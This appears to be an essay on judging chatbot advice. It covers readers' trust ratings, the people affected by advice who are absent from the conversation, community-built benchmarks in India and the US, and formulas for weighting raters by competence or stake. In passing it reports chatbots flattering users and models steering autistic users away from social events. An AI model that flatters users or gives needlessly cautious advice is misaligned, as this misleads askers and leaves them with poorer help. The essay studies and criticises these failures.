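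Another problem with trustworthiness ratings is that they record whether readers felt trust, while an adviser deserves trust only if its advice holds up over many cases. One test is whether the advice stays the same when only the wording of the question changes. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that several models failed this test. They were biased towards either "yes" or "no" in a way that people aren't, and they favoured inaction more strongly than people do. A model that leaned towards "no" would tell the woman not to call if she asked "Should I call her?" and not to stay silent if she asked "Should I stay silent?", and someone who rated only one of those replies couldn't notice the contradiction.

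Readers may also respond to the writing more than to the reasoning. In an earlier experiment, 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style accounts for the difference.

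Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that its advice would sound like his. They also used only columns that appeared after the model's release. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-4o might have learned from some of the columns and could then have borrowed Appiah's own points. With both changes, laypeople who didn't know the source still chose the chatbot's advice 59.6% of the time, so style probably doesn't fully explain their preference.

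In the same study, MBA students chose the chatbot 51.3% of the time, and a panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time. Only 11 of these experts made the choices, and the 95% interval for their figure runs from 34% to 75%, so experts in general could have a clear preference for either adviser.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, a different panel of experts also ranked chatbots' advice above the top-voted answers on Reddit, including for warmth and effectiveness. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much. Experts may therefore like some of the same qualities as everyone else, even when they notice the flattery.

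### What only the asker knows

The researchers who distrust askers' ratings also have their own views about what a good result is. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise, while Luettgau and colleagues measured mood and sleep. Neither choice is neutral for a woman who has stopped answering her mother's calls. An apology may be easy and overdue if this was their first row in ten years, but her silence may be her first healthy response if her mother has belittled her since childhood. A stranger reading her message can't tell which situation she is in unless she says so.

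She may not want a recommendation. According to Scientific American, people who ask for moral advice often want intimacy more than instruction. An expert who marks down a warm reply because it recommends nothing may have missed what she wanted.

People seeking advice also resist flattery and weak arguments more than the worst results suggest. In the choice between three chatbots, 45% did not choose the flattering one. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

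The woman is the authority on what she wants, such as more respect from her mother, but that doesn't tell her how to get it. If she thinks three months of silence will work, she is predicting how another person will react, and her confidence may come mostly from the chatbot. The conversation can also change what she wants. She may begin by wanting a civil Christmas and end up wanting her mother to admit she was wrong.

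Before the conversation, a developer could ask the person seeking advice what would count as a good result in a month's time. It would then give her one of two kinds of reply, chosen at random, and ask a month later whether she got that result. The developer would then be judging the advice by her own aims rather than by her mood, the opinions of Reddit users or a score on a depression scale.

This would take a lot of people. Suppose 50% of askers reach their aim with one kind of reply and 55% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

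(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² = 1,560 people

That makes more than 3,100 in all for a single comparison, which is more than in the UK trial. A developer can't run a trial this large for every answer, but it could run a few to find out which quick questions predict later success. Asking "Did this help you see what to do?" might predict it better than asking "Which reply do you prefer?"

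### People outside the conversation

The mother doesn't know that her daughter asked for advice, so she can't correct the story or rate the answer. She may have left an apology in a voicemail that her daughter hasn't played. Everyone who judges the reply, including the experts, hears only the daughter's side.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person involved or consider that person's perspective. When participants wrote to the other person after a flattering reply, 25 fewer out of every 100 recipients would have received an apology or an admission of fault. Yet participants rated the flattering replies higher. A reward model trained on those ratings would reflect participants' satisfaction but not the missing apologies.

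None of these experiments asked for the view of the other person in the conflict. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who have quarrelled, such as couples or parents and their adult children, with the consent of both. Each would describe the conflict separately and then rate the advice the other received. These pairs would be unusual, because people who agree to join a study together are probably still on speaking terms. But the results would at least show how often advice that pleases one person seems unfair to the other.

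There are good reasons not to give the absent person a veto. The woman asked for advice about her own life, and a good friend would partly take her side. The other person may also be the problem. A controlling husband would give the highest rating to any reply that persuaded his wife to stay. Outside a study, asking for his opinion would reveal that she had asked for advice, which could put her in danger.

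*AI for decision advice* makes a more modest proposal, suggesting that a chatbot should point out considerations beyond the user's own interests without pressing them. In the mother's case, the chatbot could ask the daughter how her mother might have understood the silence. The daughter can ignore the question or reply that her mother knows exactly what the silence means.

Developers can test for this without contacting anyone, for example by rewriting the conflict from the mother's point of view and putting it to the same chatbot. If it tells each of them that she did nothing wrong and that the other should make the first move, it is probably agreeing with whoever is typing. A rubric can also include criteria like "considers how the other person may see it" and "doesn't present guesses about the other person's motives as fact". These criteria need an exception for danger. If a woman says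 her partner threatens her, a reply should fail if it asks her to consider his feelings before asking whether she is safe.

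## What affected communities add

There are two reasons to consult a mother whose daughter has stopped calling. She knows things about the quarrel that nobody else knows, and she has to live with the result of the advice. These reasons don't always apply to the same person. The daughter's small children may lose touch with their grandmother because of the advice, but they can't explain what caused the row. A retired family counsellor may understand such rows very well and have nothing at risk. Evidence can partly settle whether affected people know things that other raters don't, but how much say their stake should give them is a question of weighting.

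### Experience as expertise

Sociologists asked who counts as an expert long before chatbots existed. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) ask whether technical decisions that affect the public should be made through the widest democratic process or based on the best expert advice. They warn that involving everyone risks paralysis, while relying only on experts can provoke popular opposition.

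One case concerns sheep farmers in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Government scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks, but they had relied on data from a different kind of soil, and the restrictions lasted for years. The farmers had no scientific training, but they knew how their sheep grazed and would react to being penned. They warned that an experiment with fenced plots wouldn't work, and the scientists later abandoned it.

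Collins and Evans considered these farmers experts, though they had no certificates. A person in London who ate lamb had a stake in the same decision but no comparable knowledge. Their theory therefore supports more public involvement in some cases and less in others. The two also worried that their colleagues, in trying to make decisions more legitimate, were removing the boundary between experts and the public altogether.

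The best-known medical example comes from the sociologist Steven Epstein's history of AIDS activism in the United States. In the 1980s, some patients in drug trials shared their pills, or had them analysed to find out whether they were taking a placebo. Others secretly took medicines that the trial's rules prohibited. Activists knew this because they and their friends were doing it, and they could tell researchers that the strict rules were spoiling the data. To propose better trials, they also had to teach themselves enough virology and statistics to argue about trial design. Researchers relaxed some of the rules on who could join a trial and what else participants could take.

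Standpoint theory, which began in feminist philosophy, gives a more general reason to expect such knowledge. It holds that people who are badly served by a social arrangement can notice features of it that others take for granted. For example, an autistic worker may discover an unwritten office rule by breaking it, while colleagues who follow the rule without thinking may not know it exists. Many standpoint theorists add that people gain this insight by reflecting on their situation and discussing it with others, not just by belonging to a group.

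The main objection is that experiencing one case doesn't tell someone about the rest. This limits some claims more than others. The former patient who had withdrawal symptoms for months can refute a promise that they always end within ten days with his own case alone. He would need data on many patients to say how often such symptoms last longer, or whether his tablets caused all of his own.

The idea of lived experience can also become too broad to be useful. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a recurring criticism that the concept lacks scientific rigour, and try to answer it with a framework for developers. But they also want developers to draw on the lived experience of health practitioners, meaning the expertise they gain through years of practice. By that definition, a psychiatrist who has watched patients go through withdrawal also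 has lived experience of it, so the term no longer distinguishes his knowledge from theirs.

### Health chatbots in India

For STELA, a project published in 2024, researchers held discussion groups where they asked underrepresented communities in the United States to write rules for chatbots. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, had people in India write test questions and mark the answers. They cite an earlier study as evidence that local people notice things outsiders miss. In that study, raters from outside a region were more likely than local raters to accept exaggerated or stereotyped depictions of it as representative.

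The Samiksha project ran from June to August 2025. The researchers began by interviewing representatives of five civil society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The representatives described what people ask and what makes a reply good or bad. The researchers used these interviews to draw up eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older people, plus a category for everything else.

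Karya, an Indian organisation that provides paid digital work, then recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They each wrote 54 questions from scratch, for a total of 810. One person wrote that older women at home say a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth, but doctors at the hospital prevent it. Another had diabetes and didn't feel like taking the medication. In one of the example questions that the organisations had inspired, a patient's gynaecologist tells her mother everything, and the patient wants to change doctors without making it awkward.

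Questions like these rarely appear in medical exams, and they are the strongest evidence that the community added something. A clinician could answer the breastfeeding question but might not have thought to test whether a chatbot can handle a family that disagrees with the hospital. The question is also a good test because both sides may be right. The World Health Organization recommends starting breastfeeding within an hour of birth, so the older women are right about the general rule, but the hospital may have a reason to delay in a particular case.

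The questions still have gaps. When the researchers gave an example about snakebite, several people wrote about rat bites. The questions also tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice. The writers were aged 19 to 36, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Many of the people the organisations work with are poorer, more rural or older than the writers, so carers wrote the questions about old age.

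Three language models answered the questions. Then 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose the better of two answers. Hamna and colleagues compared the speakers' judgments with those of two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, because models are a cheap and common substitute for human raters. The speakers and both judge models ranked Meta's Llama 3.1 last. The speakers most often preferred Qwen3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, while GPT-4o preferred the answers from Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3 above its own answers.

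The correlation between people's marks and each model's marks was only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two models. Random error in people's marks could explain some of this. If a model measured exactly what people measured, and did so without error, the correlation would be the square root of the reliability of people's marks. A correlation of 0.13 would then require a reliability of

0.13² = 0.017

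This is far below even the 0.269 for the three psychiatrists who marked mental health answers, so random error in people's marks probably doesn't fully explain it. The correlation is also low partly because the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which left little variation to compare. People and models probably did judge the answers differently, but the low correlation makes the difference look larger than it is.

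These results don't show that the community was right. Hamna and colleagues say that human raters penalised subtle factual errors that the models overlooked, but the study had no reference answers to check this against, and the raters themselves found accuracy hard to judge. The researchers also didn't compare the raters with clinicians. In a better test, clinicians and community members would list the faults in the same answers, and someone would then check the faults that only one group found. If community members often found real faults that clinicians missed, the case for including them would be much stronger.

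### Peer specialists in mental health

Peer specialists have been through mental illness or addiction and have long practice in supporting people in similar situations. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Chai and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 people who use their services. All came through one New Jersey organisation that was interested in a chatbot to recommend services and activities.

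The participants read short comics in which a peer specialist used such a chatbot with a client, then discussed its benefits and risks and how to reduce the risks. The researchers chose comics because some participants had trouble reading or little experience with technology. The peer specialists and the service users met separately so each group could speak freely.

Participants in both groups saw benefits. One service user complained that a Google search gives "too many choices", and others liked the idea of a short summary of what they needed. But they also worried that generic advice would ignore local conditions. Peer specialists routinely check whether a service has a waiting list and whether the client can get there and has the right documents. A chatbot's list of housing services could be accurate but useless to someone without identity papers. A peer specialist judging the list would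 probably notice this problem, but a psychiatrist might not.

Peng and colleagues place more emphasis on what they call relational authority. In peer support, people accept guidance because the adviser has been through something similar and treats them as an equal. Participants feared that if the chatbot's suggestions came first, the peer specialist would just carry them out. They wanted a peer specialist to interpret every suggestion before anyone acted on it. Rating a chatbot's text would not reveal this problem, since the same words could help or harm the relationship depending on how the peer specialist used them.

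This evidence is about expectations, since none of the service users had used a chatbot during peer support and five had never used one. The researchers also showed participants examples of risks and solutions, which may have influenced their answers. Like lawyers, peer specialists have an interest in the outcome, because a chatbot could make their skills less valuable. A service user who would rather ask a chatbot than wait for an appointment might not share the specialists' concern about authority.

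### Autistic workers and a job counsellor

Most of these projects did not compare the affected people's verdicts with an expert's. *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) did so for advice about communication at work. The participants were 11 autistic adults, nine women and two men, most with degrees. All 11 said they had trouble with ambiguous instructions, and several said colleagues judged them for asking for details. Five said they had nobody to rely on for advice. One had stopped consulting her husband because his reactions were "pretty hurtful".

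Each participant asked two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper, about real problems they had at work. Paprika ran on GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student with three years of work experience, pretending to be a chatbot. Participants had up to four ten-minute conversations, alternating between the two, and rated each one on seven-point scales.

| | GPT-4 | Disguised human |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5.75 | 4.20 |
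| Understood me | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would use in future | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependable | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. At first GPT-4 wrote longer replies and answered a little faster, so for the last five participants the researchers slowed it down and kept its replies to a similar length. The gap in helpfulness widened, to 5.67 for GPT-4 against 3.44 for the student. Participants liked GPT-4's numbered lists, privacy and polite tone, and felt they could ask it anything. The student often asked questions before giving advice, which seven participants found a nuisance. Four participants worried that GPT-4 made assumptions about their situation instead of asking.

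A professional counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic university students then spent two and a half hours reviewing the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's advice similar to her own, and called its suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor "perfect". But she thought other parts could mislead people. GPT-4 told one user to be approachable and start a casual conversation, without explaining what "approachable" means to someone who finds eye contact difficult. It advised people to embrace their unique qualities, though many autistic people have got into trouble for doing that. Its advice on requesting changes at work assumed the supervisor would agree, which left the person unprepared for a refusal. She rated the student's advice satisfactory, with no reservations.

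### Two readings of the disagreement

The counsellor may have seen dangers that the workers couldn't. The workers rated the advice before trying it, so they didn't know whether it would work. Each knew her own workplace, but the counsellor had worked with many autistic people and could predict where a plan might fail. Much of the workers' praise was also for how the advice was presented, and clear formatting doesn't make a plan more likely to succeed.

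People who aren't autistic also tend to rate chatbots above human advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding how much to donate found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But when advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, and neither kind of adviser changed what people gave. The autistic workers' preference for GPT-4 may therefore have little to do with special knowledge of what autistic workers need.

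Jang and colleagues lean towards the other possibility, that the counsellor had a different aim. They connect her role with the medical model of disability, which treats autism as a condition for the individual to manage, so that good advice helps the worker fit in. The social model places the problem in the workplace and its unwritten rules. *NeuroBridge* (2025), which describes a tool to help non-autistic people understand autistic people, also criticises most technology in this area for teaching disabled people to adapt to dominant norms. If the dispute is about whether a worker should hide her autistic traits to keep her job, the counsellor's training gives her no special authority to settle it.

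But most of her criticisms don't fit this explanation. She took the worker's side when she faulted GPT-4 for assuming that its users weren't autistic. She did so again when she objected to it telling a veterinary assistant to make the patient's well-being and satisfaction her top priority, because this could push the assistant to overwork. When she warned about embracing unique qualities, she did ask people to hold back, but she was also predicting how colleagues would react, and she may be right.

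The workers and the counsellor may have disagreed less than the study suggests, because they compared GPT-4 with different things. The workers compared it with an unhelpful supervisor, a hurtful relative or nobody at all, while the counsellor compared it with her own coaching, which few of the workers could get. The advice could easily be worse than her coaching but still better than a worker's alternatives.

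Her verdict also needs checking, because she was only one counsellor and seems to be the practitioner who had told the student beforehand how to support an autistic colleague. Her approval of the student's replies is therefore not surprising. The 11 workers can't represent autistic people in general either, especially those who don't speak or who have an intellectual disability.

The researchers could have learned more by taking the counsellor's objections back to the workers. If a worker could explain what she would do to seem approachable, the counsellor had underestimated her; otherwise, the worker had probably overlooked a gap in the advice. A follow-up a month later could show whether workers who asked for changes at work had received them. Several counsellors, including some who are autistic themselves, could mark the same conversations without knowing who wrote the advice.

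More recent evidence also suggests that autistic users notice dangers themselves. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*. The users valued ChatGPT for organising tasks, calming them down and translating what non-autistic people meant, but their posts also revealed risks, including reinforced delusions and the loss of an authentic identity. People who post about ChatGPT may have stronger views than other users. Still, users can like a chatbot while knowing its faults, and a rating after ten minutes is unlikely to show both.

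### Who speaks for a group

A developer who wants to consult autistic people has to choose which ones. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, show how much this choice can matter. They asked six language models for advice on everyday decisions, such as whether to go for drinks with colleagues, and varied whether the user mentioned being autistic. Across 345,000 replies, the models more often advised users who mentioned it to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance.

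The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic people about this advice. When a model discouraged a user from pursuing a romantic partner, one participant was furious and said it could do real harm, while another thought it "kind of makes sense". Some welcomed cautious advice because it could protect them from burnout, but others found it infantilising. The same person could find it helpful in one situation and patronising in another. A panel with only one autistic member would have reported whichever view that member held.

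Participants' opinions also depended on what the researchers showed them. Several assumed the models were biased when they saw charts of the recommendations, then softened that view after reading the models' explanations. The explanations may have corrected a hasty judgment, or merely made a stereotype sound considerate. Developers should therefore record people's verdicts before and after they read an explanation.

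Wohn and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they want to be protected or encouraged to take a chance. This seems better than looking for one correct level of caution for all autistic people, but the researchers haven't tested it, and they acknowledge that someone asking for help may not know which she needs. Meanwhile, a developer can report how opinions split instead of averaging them, and have the chatbot ask what the user hopes to get out of the evening.

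Organisations that speak for a community can be just as divided. In Samiksha, one organisation wanted reassuring replies even if they were slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Organisations also reported that community health workers preferred short answers and patients preferred longer, more comforting ones. Hamna and colleagues combined these views into one set of criteria. Separate criteria for patients and health workers would have preserved the difference in their preferences, and a chatbot could then ask which of them it was talking to.

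Representatives can also come to differ from the people they represent. Epstein describes how AIDS activists who had mastered the science became specialists themselves, and how women and people of colour objected that a mostly white, male group didn't speak for them. The organisations in Samiksha said their own observations couldn't replace hearing from users, so the project also recruited individuals. Recruiting through an organisation also introduces bias. The New Jersey study found service users through peer specialists' professional networks, which probably excluded clients who had fallen out with a peer specialist. Separate meetings let people speak more freely, but they don't correct the bias in who is invited.

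### Pay, distress and influence

Payment differed widely between these projects. The New Jersey participants each received a $60 gift card for about an hour, the amount the partner organisation recommended. The autistic workers received $20 for 90 minutes, or about $13 an hour. In Samiksha, people earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation, so writing 54 questions earned 540 rupees, or roughly $6. The five civil society organisations weren't paid.

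Lack of money probably limited what the organisations could contribute. They were willing to give a few hour-long interviews, but had little capacity to write model answers or mark replies against detailed criteria. Their knowledge of local health problems would have been most useful for those tasks, since the individual raters struggled with accuracy. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organisations in future, but there is no evidence yet on whether this would get them more involved.

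Reading about suicide, miscarriage or abuse can distress anyone, especially someone who has been through it. Samiksha let people skip any topic when they wrote questions, and told them not to include personal information. The New Jersey comics used invented characters, so nobody had to discuss their own crisis. These precautions are sensible and easy to take, though it isn't known how much distress they prevent. But a woman who skips questions about miscarriage may be the person who knows most about bad advice on it. A developer could offer her a private interview or a written form, and let her decide later whether to submit it.

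Even well-paid and careful consultation can leave the product unchanged. The organisations in Samiksha asked for chatbots that ask for missing details before answering, reassure people without giving orders, and take account of the user's family. These requests became four general criteria that could apply to almost any chatbot. A reply that told a young wife to discuss contraception openly with her mother-in-law could get full marks for clarity, helpfulness and completeness from a rater who wasn't thinking about her family. Hamna and colleagues explain that they tested single replies, not whole conversations, but a single reply can ask a question, so raters could have marked whether it did.

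A simple remedy is to send the final criteria back to the people who made the requests and ask what is missing. Hamna and colleagues plan to do this in later rounds. The developer could also publish each request, what it did about it and why, much as OpenAI reported what it did with the proposals from its public survey. Neither step obliges a developer to change anything. The AIDS activists had more leverage because researchers couldn't run trials without patients willing to follow the rules. A chatbot company can usually find other raters, so a community that wants more influence may have to ask for a say in the release before it agrees to help.

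## How much weight each group should get

When psychiatrists, former patients and the public rate a reply differently, a developer who needs a single verdict has to decide how much each rating counts. Giving every rater one vote is also a choice, and it favours the largest group. Some people's ratings can justifiably count more because they are more competent to judge or because they have more at stake, but these two reasons require different formulas, and a developer who confuses them can give the most weight to the wrong people.

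### Weighting by competence

Suppose raters have to say whether a claim in a chatbot's reply is true, such as that withdrawal symptoms can last for months. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in how well they can identify the right choice. If a rater is right with probability p, and the raters judge independently, the best rule is to give each vote the weight

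weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

and go with the side that has more weight in total.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the rater's odds of being right. An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so when she calls a claim true, its odds of being true quadruple. A second rater's verdict multiplies the odds again. Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the multiplication into addition, so the developer can add up the weights on each side.

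The expert's weight is ln 4, or 1.39. A lay rater who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. If the expert calls a claim false and the lay raters call it true, she outweighs three of them, whose weights total 1.22, but four of them outweigh her with a total of 1.62. Even then, the chance that the four are right is only about 56%.

The gap between real experts and laypeople may be smaller. *ClinAlign* gives a rough estimate that a physician picks the better of two medical answers about 82% of the time and an ordinary user 66 to 72% of the time. The physician's weight is then 1.52 and the user's is between 0.66 and 0.94, so two or three users who agree would outweigh one physician. People who find that hard to accept probably doubt that users make mistakes independently, and they have good reason to.

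Suppose 101 lay raters judge every claim, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, far more often than one expert. But the 60% could be an average. Each rater might be right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the claims and only 30% of the time on the rest, where fluent, confident prose misleads most of them. The majority would then be right on nearly all of the easier claims and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so it would be right about 75% of the time overall. The expert alone would do better, even if a thousand more lay raters were added.

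On the misleading claims, a lay rater's weight is ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85. The negative weight means that a lay vote for such a claim is evidence against it. To use this weight, a developer would have to know in advance which claims are misleading, and would then have little need for the raters. A more practical approach is to test raters on questions with known answers, sorted by topic and style, and give them little or no weight where they do badly.

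A single value of p can also hide which kind of mistake people make. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. A verdict of "valid" therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is accurate by only 0.95 / 0.87 = 1.09, which is a weight of 0.09. A verdict of "not valid" divides the odds by 0.13 / 0.05 = 2.6, which is a weight of 0.96. Outweighing an expert with a weight of 1.39 would take 16 independent approvals but only two independent rejections. A developer who treats lay readers' approvals and rejections as equally informative loses most of what those readers can contribute to fact-checking.

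The formula also assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists this among the conditions for the weighted majority rule, along with independent votes and shared preferences. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* links the best rule to the decision-maker's preferences and biases as well as the advisers' competence. Suppose approving a false claim about a dose is 20 times as bad as rejecting a true one, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. The developer should then approve the claim only if the odds that it is true are at least 20 to 1, which requires a net weight of ln 20 = 3.00. Two experts who agree have a combined weight of only 2.77, so a third would also have to agree.

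Each person's p is hard to estimate. If a rater gets 16 of 20 test questions right, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and her weight anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.4. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by estimating one weight for a whole group. The test can also favor experts. If a panel of experts supplies the answers, experts will score well even where their whole profession is mistaken. A developer can reduce this bias by using questions that trials or official records have settled.

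### Weighting by stake

Nitzan and Paroush's rule assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is fair when the question is whether a claim is true. The assumption fails when the psychiatrist cares most about preventing a relapse and the woman on the antidepressant cares most about her weight, because there is no longer one right answer against which to measure p.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to extra votes on such questions. Knowing which treatments work doesn't necessarily help an expert understand other people's interests or make her want to advance them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes. Experts can still influence the result by giving reasons that persuade the voters.

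Their own proposal builds on the all-affected principle, an older idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that this includes far more people than it seems to. Suppose a developer has money to improve its chatbot's answers about either medication or eviction. If it chooses medication, only patients notice a change, but tenants miss out on better answers. We can't restrict the vote to the people whose lives the decision changes, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. Goodin therefore counted everyone the decision might affect and concluded that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

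He accepted that this is impractical, but he wasn't worried about including too many people because he expected those with no interest in a question to vote at random, so that their votes would cancel out. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) objects that people without a real stake often vote based on trivial interests, old prejudices or a wish to run other people's lives.

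Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters oppose an answer that affects them, and the other 950 have nothing at stake. If the 950 choose at random, the 50 get their way about 95% of the time, as Goodin expected. If each of the 950 has a 55% chance of favouring the answer, perhaps because it is slightly warmer, the 50 lose about 92% of the time. Raters who compare chatbots' answers rarely choose at random, since most of them like warmth.

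Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give people power in proportion to their stakes. In a choice between two options, a person's weight is the difference in how well each option serves her interests. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the total weight behind an option equals what its supporters would gain from it, and the total weight against it equals what its opponents would lose. The option therefore wins exactly when the total gains are greater than the total losses.

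### A line that most people like

The chatbot in the antidepressant example ended by saying that most people are eventually glad to be free of medication. Suppose 5 of 100 raters take antidepressants long term, and this line makes them doubt a treatment they need. The other 95 find it mildly encouraging, so the line stays if every vote counts equally.

To apply stake weights, suppose each of the 95 people who like the line gains 1 point from it and each of the 5 long-term patients loses 30. The total is then 95 for keeping the line and 150 against, so the line is removed. It would stay if each patient lost less than 95 / 5 = 19 points. At 15 points each, for example, the total against would be 75.

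With the same invented numbers, and a psychiatrist who neither gains nor loses from the line, the two kinds of weight can point in opposite directions:

| Rater | Chance of being right about facts | Weight for competence | Weight for stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Long-term patient | 60% | 0.41 | 30 |
| Other member of the public | 60% | 0.41 | 1 |

The psychiatrist's judgment should carry the most weight on the factual question of whether most people are glad to stop, but she should have no vote of her own on whether the chatbot should treat stopping as success. Multiplying the two weights would be a mistake, because her zero on the second question would also remove her influence on the first.

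A rater's stake, and therefore their weight, also depends on which replies are being compared. If both replies contain the line about being free of medication, long-term patients have no more at stake in the choice than anyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that working out weights for every pair of options may be tedious, but they reject the objection that voting would be unnecessary if the stakes were known. For example, a developer may be fairly sure that the line matters much more to long-term patients without knowing whether they find it hopeful or hurtful.

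Their rule can also give more weight to people who are badly off. In the simplest version, a point gained or lost counts the same for everyone. Suppose the 95 are each at 81 points on a well-being scale and the line raises them to 82, while the five patients are each at 36 and it lowers them to 20. The gains total 95 and the losses 80, so the developer keeps the line. If the developer instead compares the square roots of these scores, each point counts for more when a person has fewer of them. The gains then total 5.3 and the losses 7.6, so the developer removes the line. The developer can't use a survey to determine which calculation is fairer.

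Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use a case with three voters to show a problem with equal votes when each person cares intensely about a different question. In a chatbot version of the case, patients want warnings about withdrawal, tenants want court deadlines, and Muslim users want rulings that name the school they come from. Each group slightly dislikes the extra length that the other two requests would add. If the groups are the same size and everyone has one vote, all three requests fail by two to one, even though each group would gladly have accepted the other additions to get its own. All three pass if votes are weighted by how much each voter has at stake.

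### Who measures the stakes

The numbers above are invented, and a developer would need real ones. Lagerspetz thinks the difficulty of getting them is the main weakness of stake weighting. Before anyone can calculate weights, people have to agree on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, by how much, and how to balance those interests fairly. Most political disputes are about these questions. He also points out that governments have defended unequal votes on similar grounds before. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, people once had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid, supposedly because public decisions had more effect on those who paid more.

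Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes using a theory of justice, which would count the poor man's losses for more than the landowner's. Angell and Huseby reply that citizens disagree about justice too, so this settles by definition a question they should have decided together. They would measure only how much a decision affects a person's life, without adjusting for whether society has treated her unfairly. That is simpler, but somebody still has to do the measuring.

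For chatbots, the developer usually estimates these stakes, and its revenue may depend on the answer. A company that wanted to keep a popular line in its replies could set the patients' loss at 15 and report that it had weighed their interests fairly. It should at least publish the stakes it assumed and the point at which the result would change. Patients might find it hard to prove that they lose 30 points each, but they could argue about whether the loss is above or below 19.

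Raters could also state their own stakes, but if a bigger stake brings more influence, they have a reason to exaggerate. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggest giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. A rater with 20 points could put 15 on the question about antidepressants and one on each of five others. She would gain nothing by claiming to care about everything. Angell and Huseby object that someone affected by many decisions would have less say in each, which seems unfair to a patient who is also facing eviction. But they accept that this scheme would probably be easier to run than one that has to measure everyone's stakes.

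Lagerspetz's deeper objection is that equal votes express citizens' equal standing, regardless of whom a law affects. Goodin seems to agree about states. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's collection (2024), he notes that some laws affect citizens much more than others, but that citizens should have the same single vote on all of them. This objection is weaker for a chatbot's answers, because the people who rate them aren't acting as citizens. Lagerspetz also observes that hospitals, universities and firms often give affected groups a special voice. He thinks being affected at least gives people a right to be heard, though this falls well short of a weighted vote.

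Some of the people a reply affects can't vote, such as the mother whose daughter has stopped calling, or the small grandchildren. When someone can't represent herself, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give her share to the trustee most likely to take correct account of her interests. A developer could ask a few raters to read each reply about a family quarrel on behalf of the absent relative. They would be guessing at the relative's interests, but equal votes among the other raters leave those interests out.

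Weights matter mostly for defaults, meaning what the chatbot does before it knows anything about the person asking. If a decision affects only the woman taking the antidepressant, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives her all the power over it. *Defining the demos* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that democracy is about people's agency and that it is often better to ask which actions are permissible. The chatbot can ask her whether she wants to be free of medication, and survey results should not overrule her answer.

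### A precedent in health economics

Health economists have argued for decades about whether to trust the people affected or the public. To compare treatments, they often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0. In one common method, people say how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years in a poorer state. Someone who would accept seven years gives that state a value of 0.7. Researchers can ask patients about their own health, or describe the state to members of the public and ask them to imagine it.

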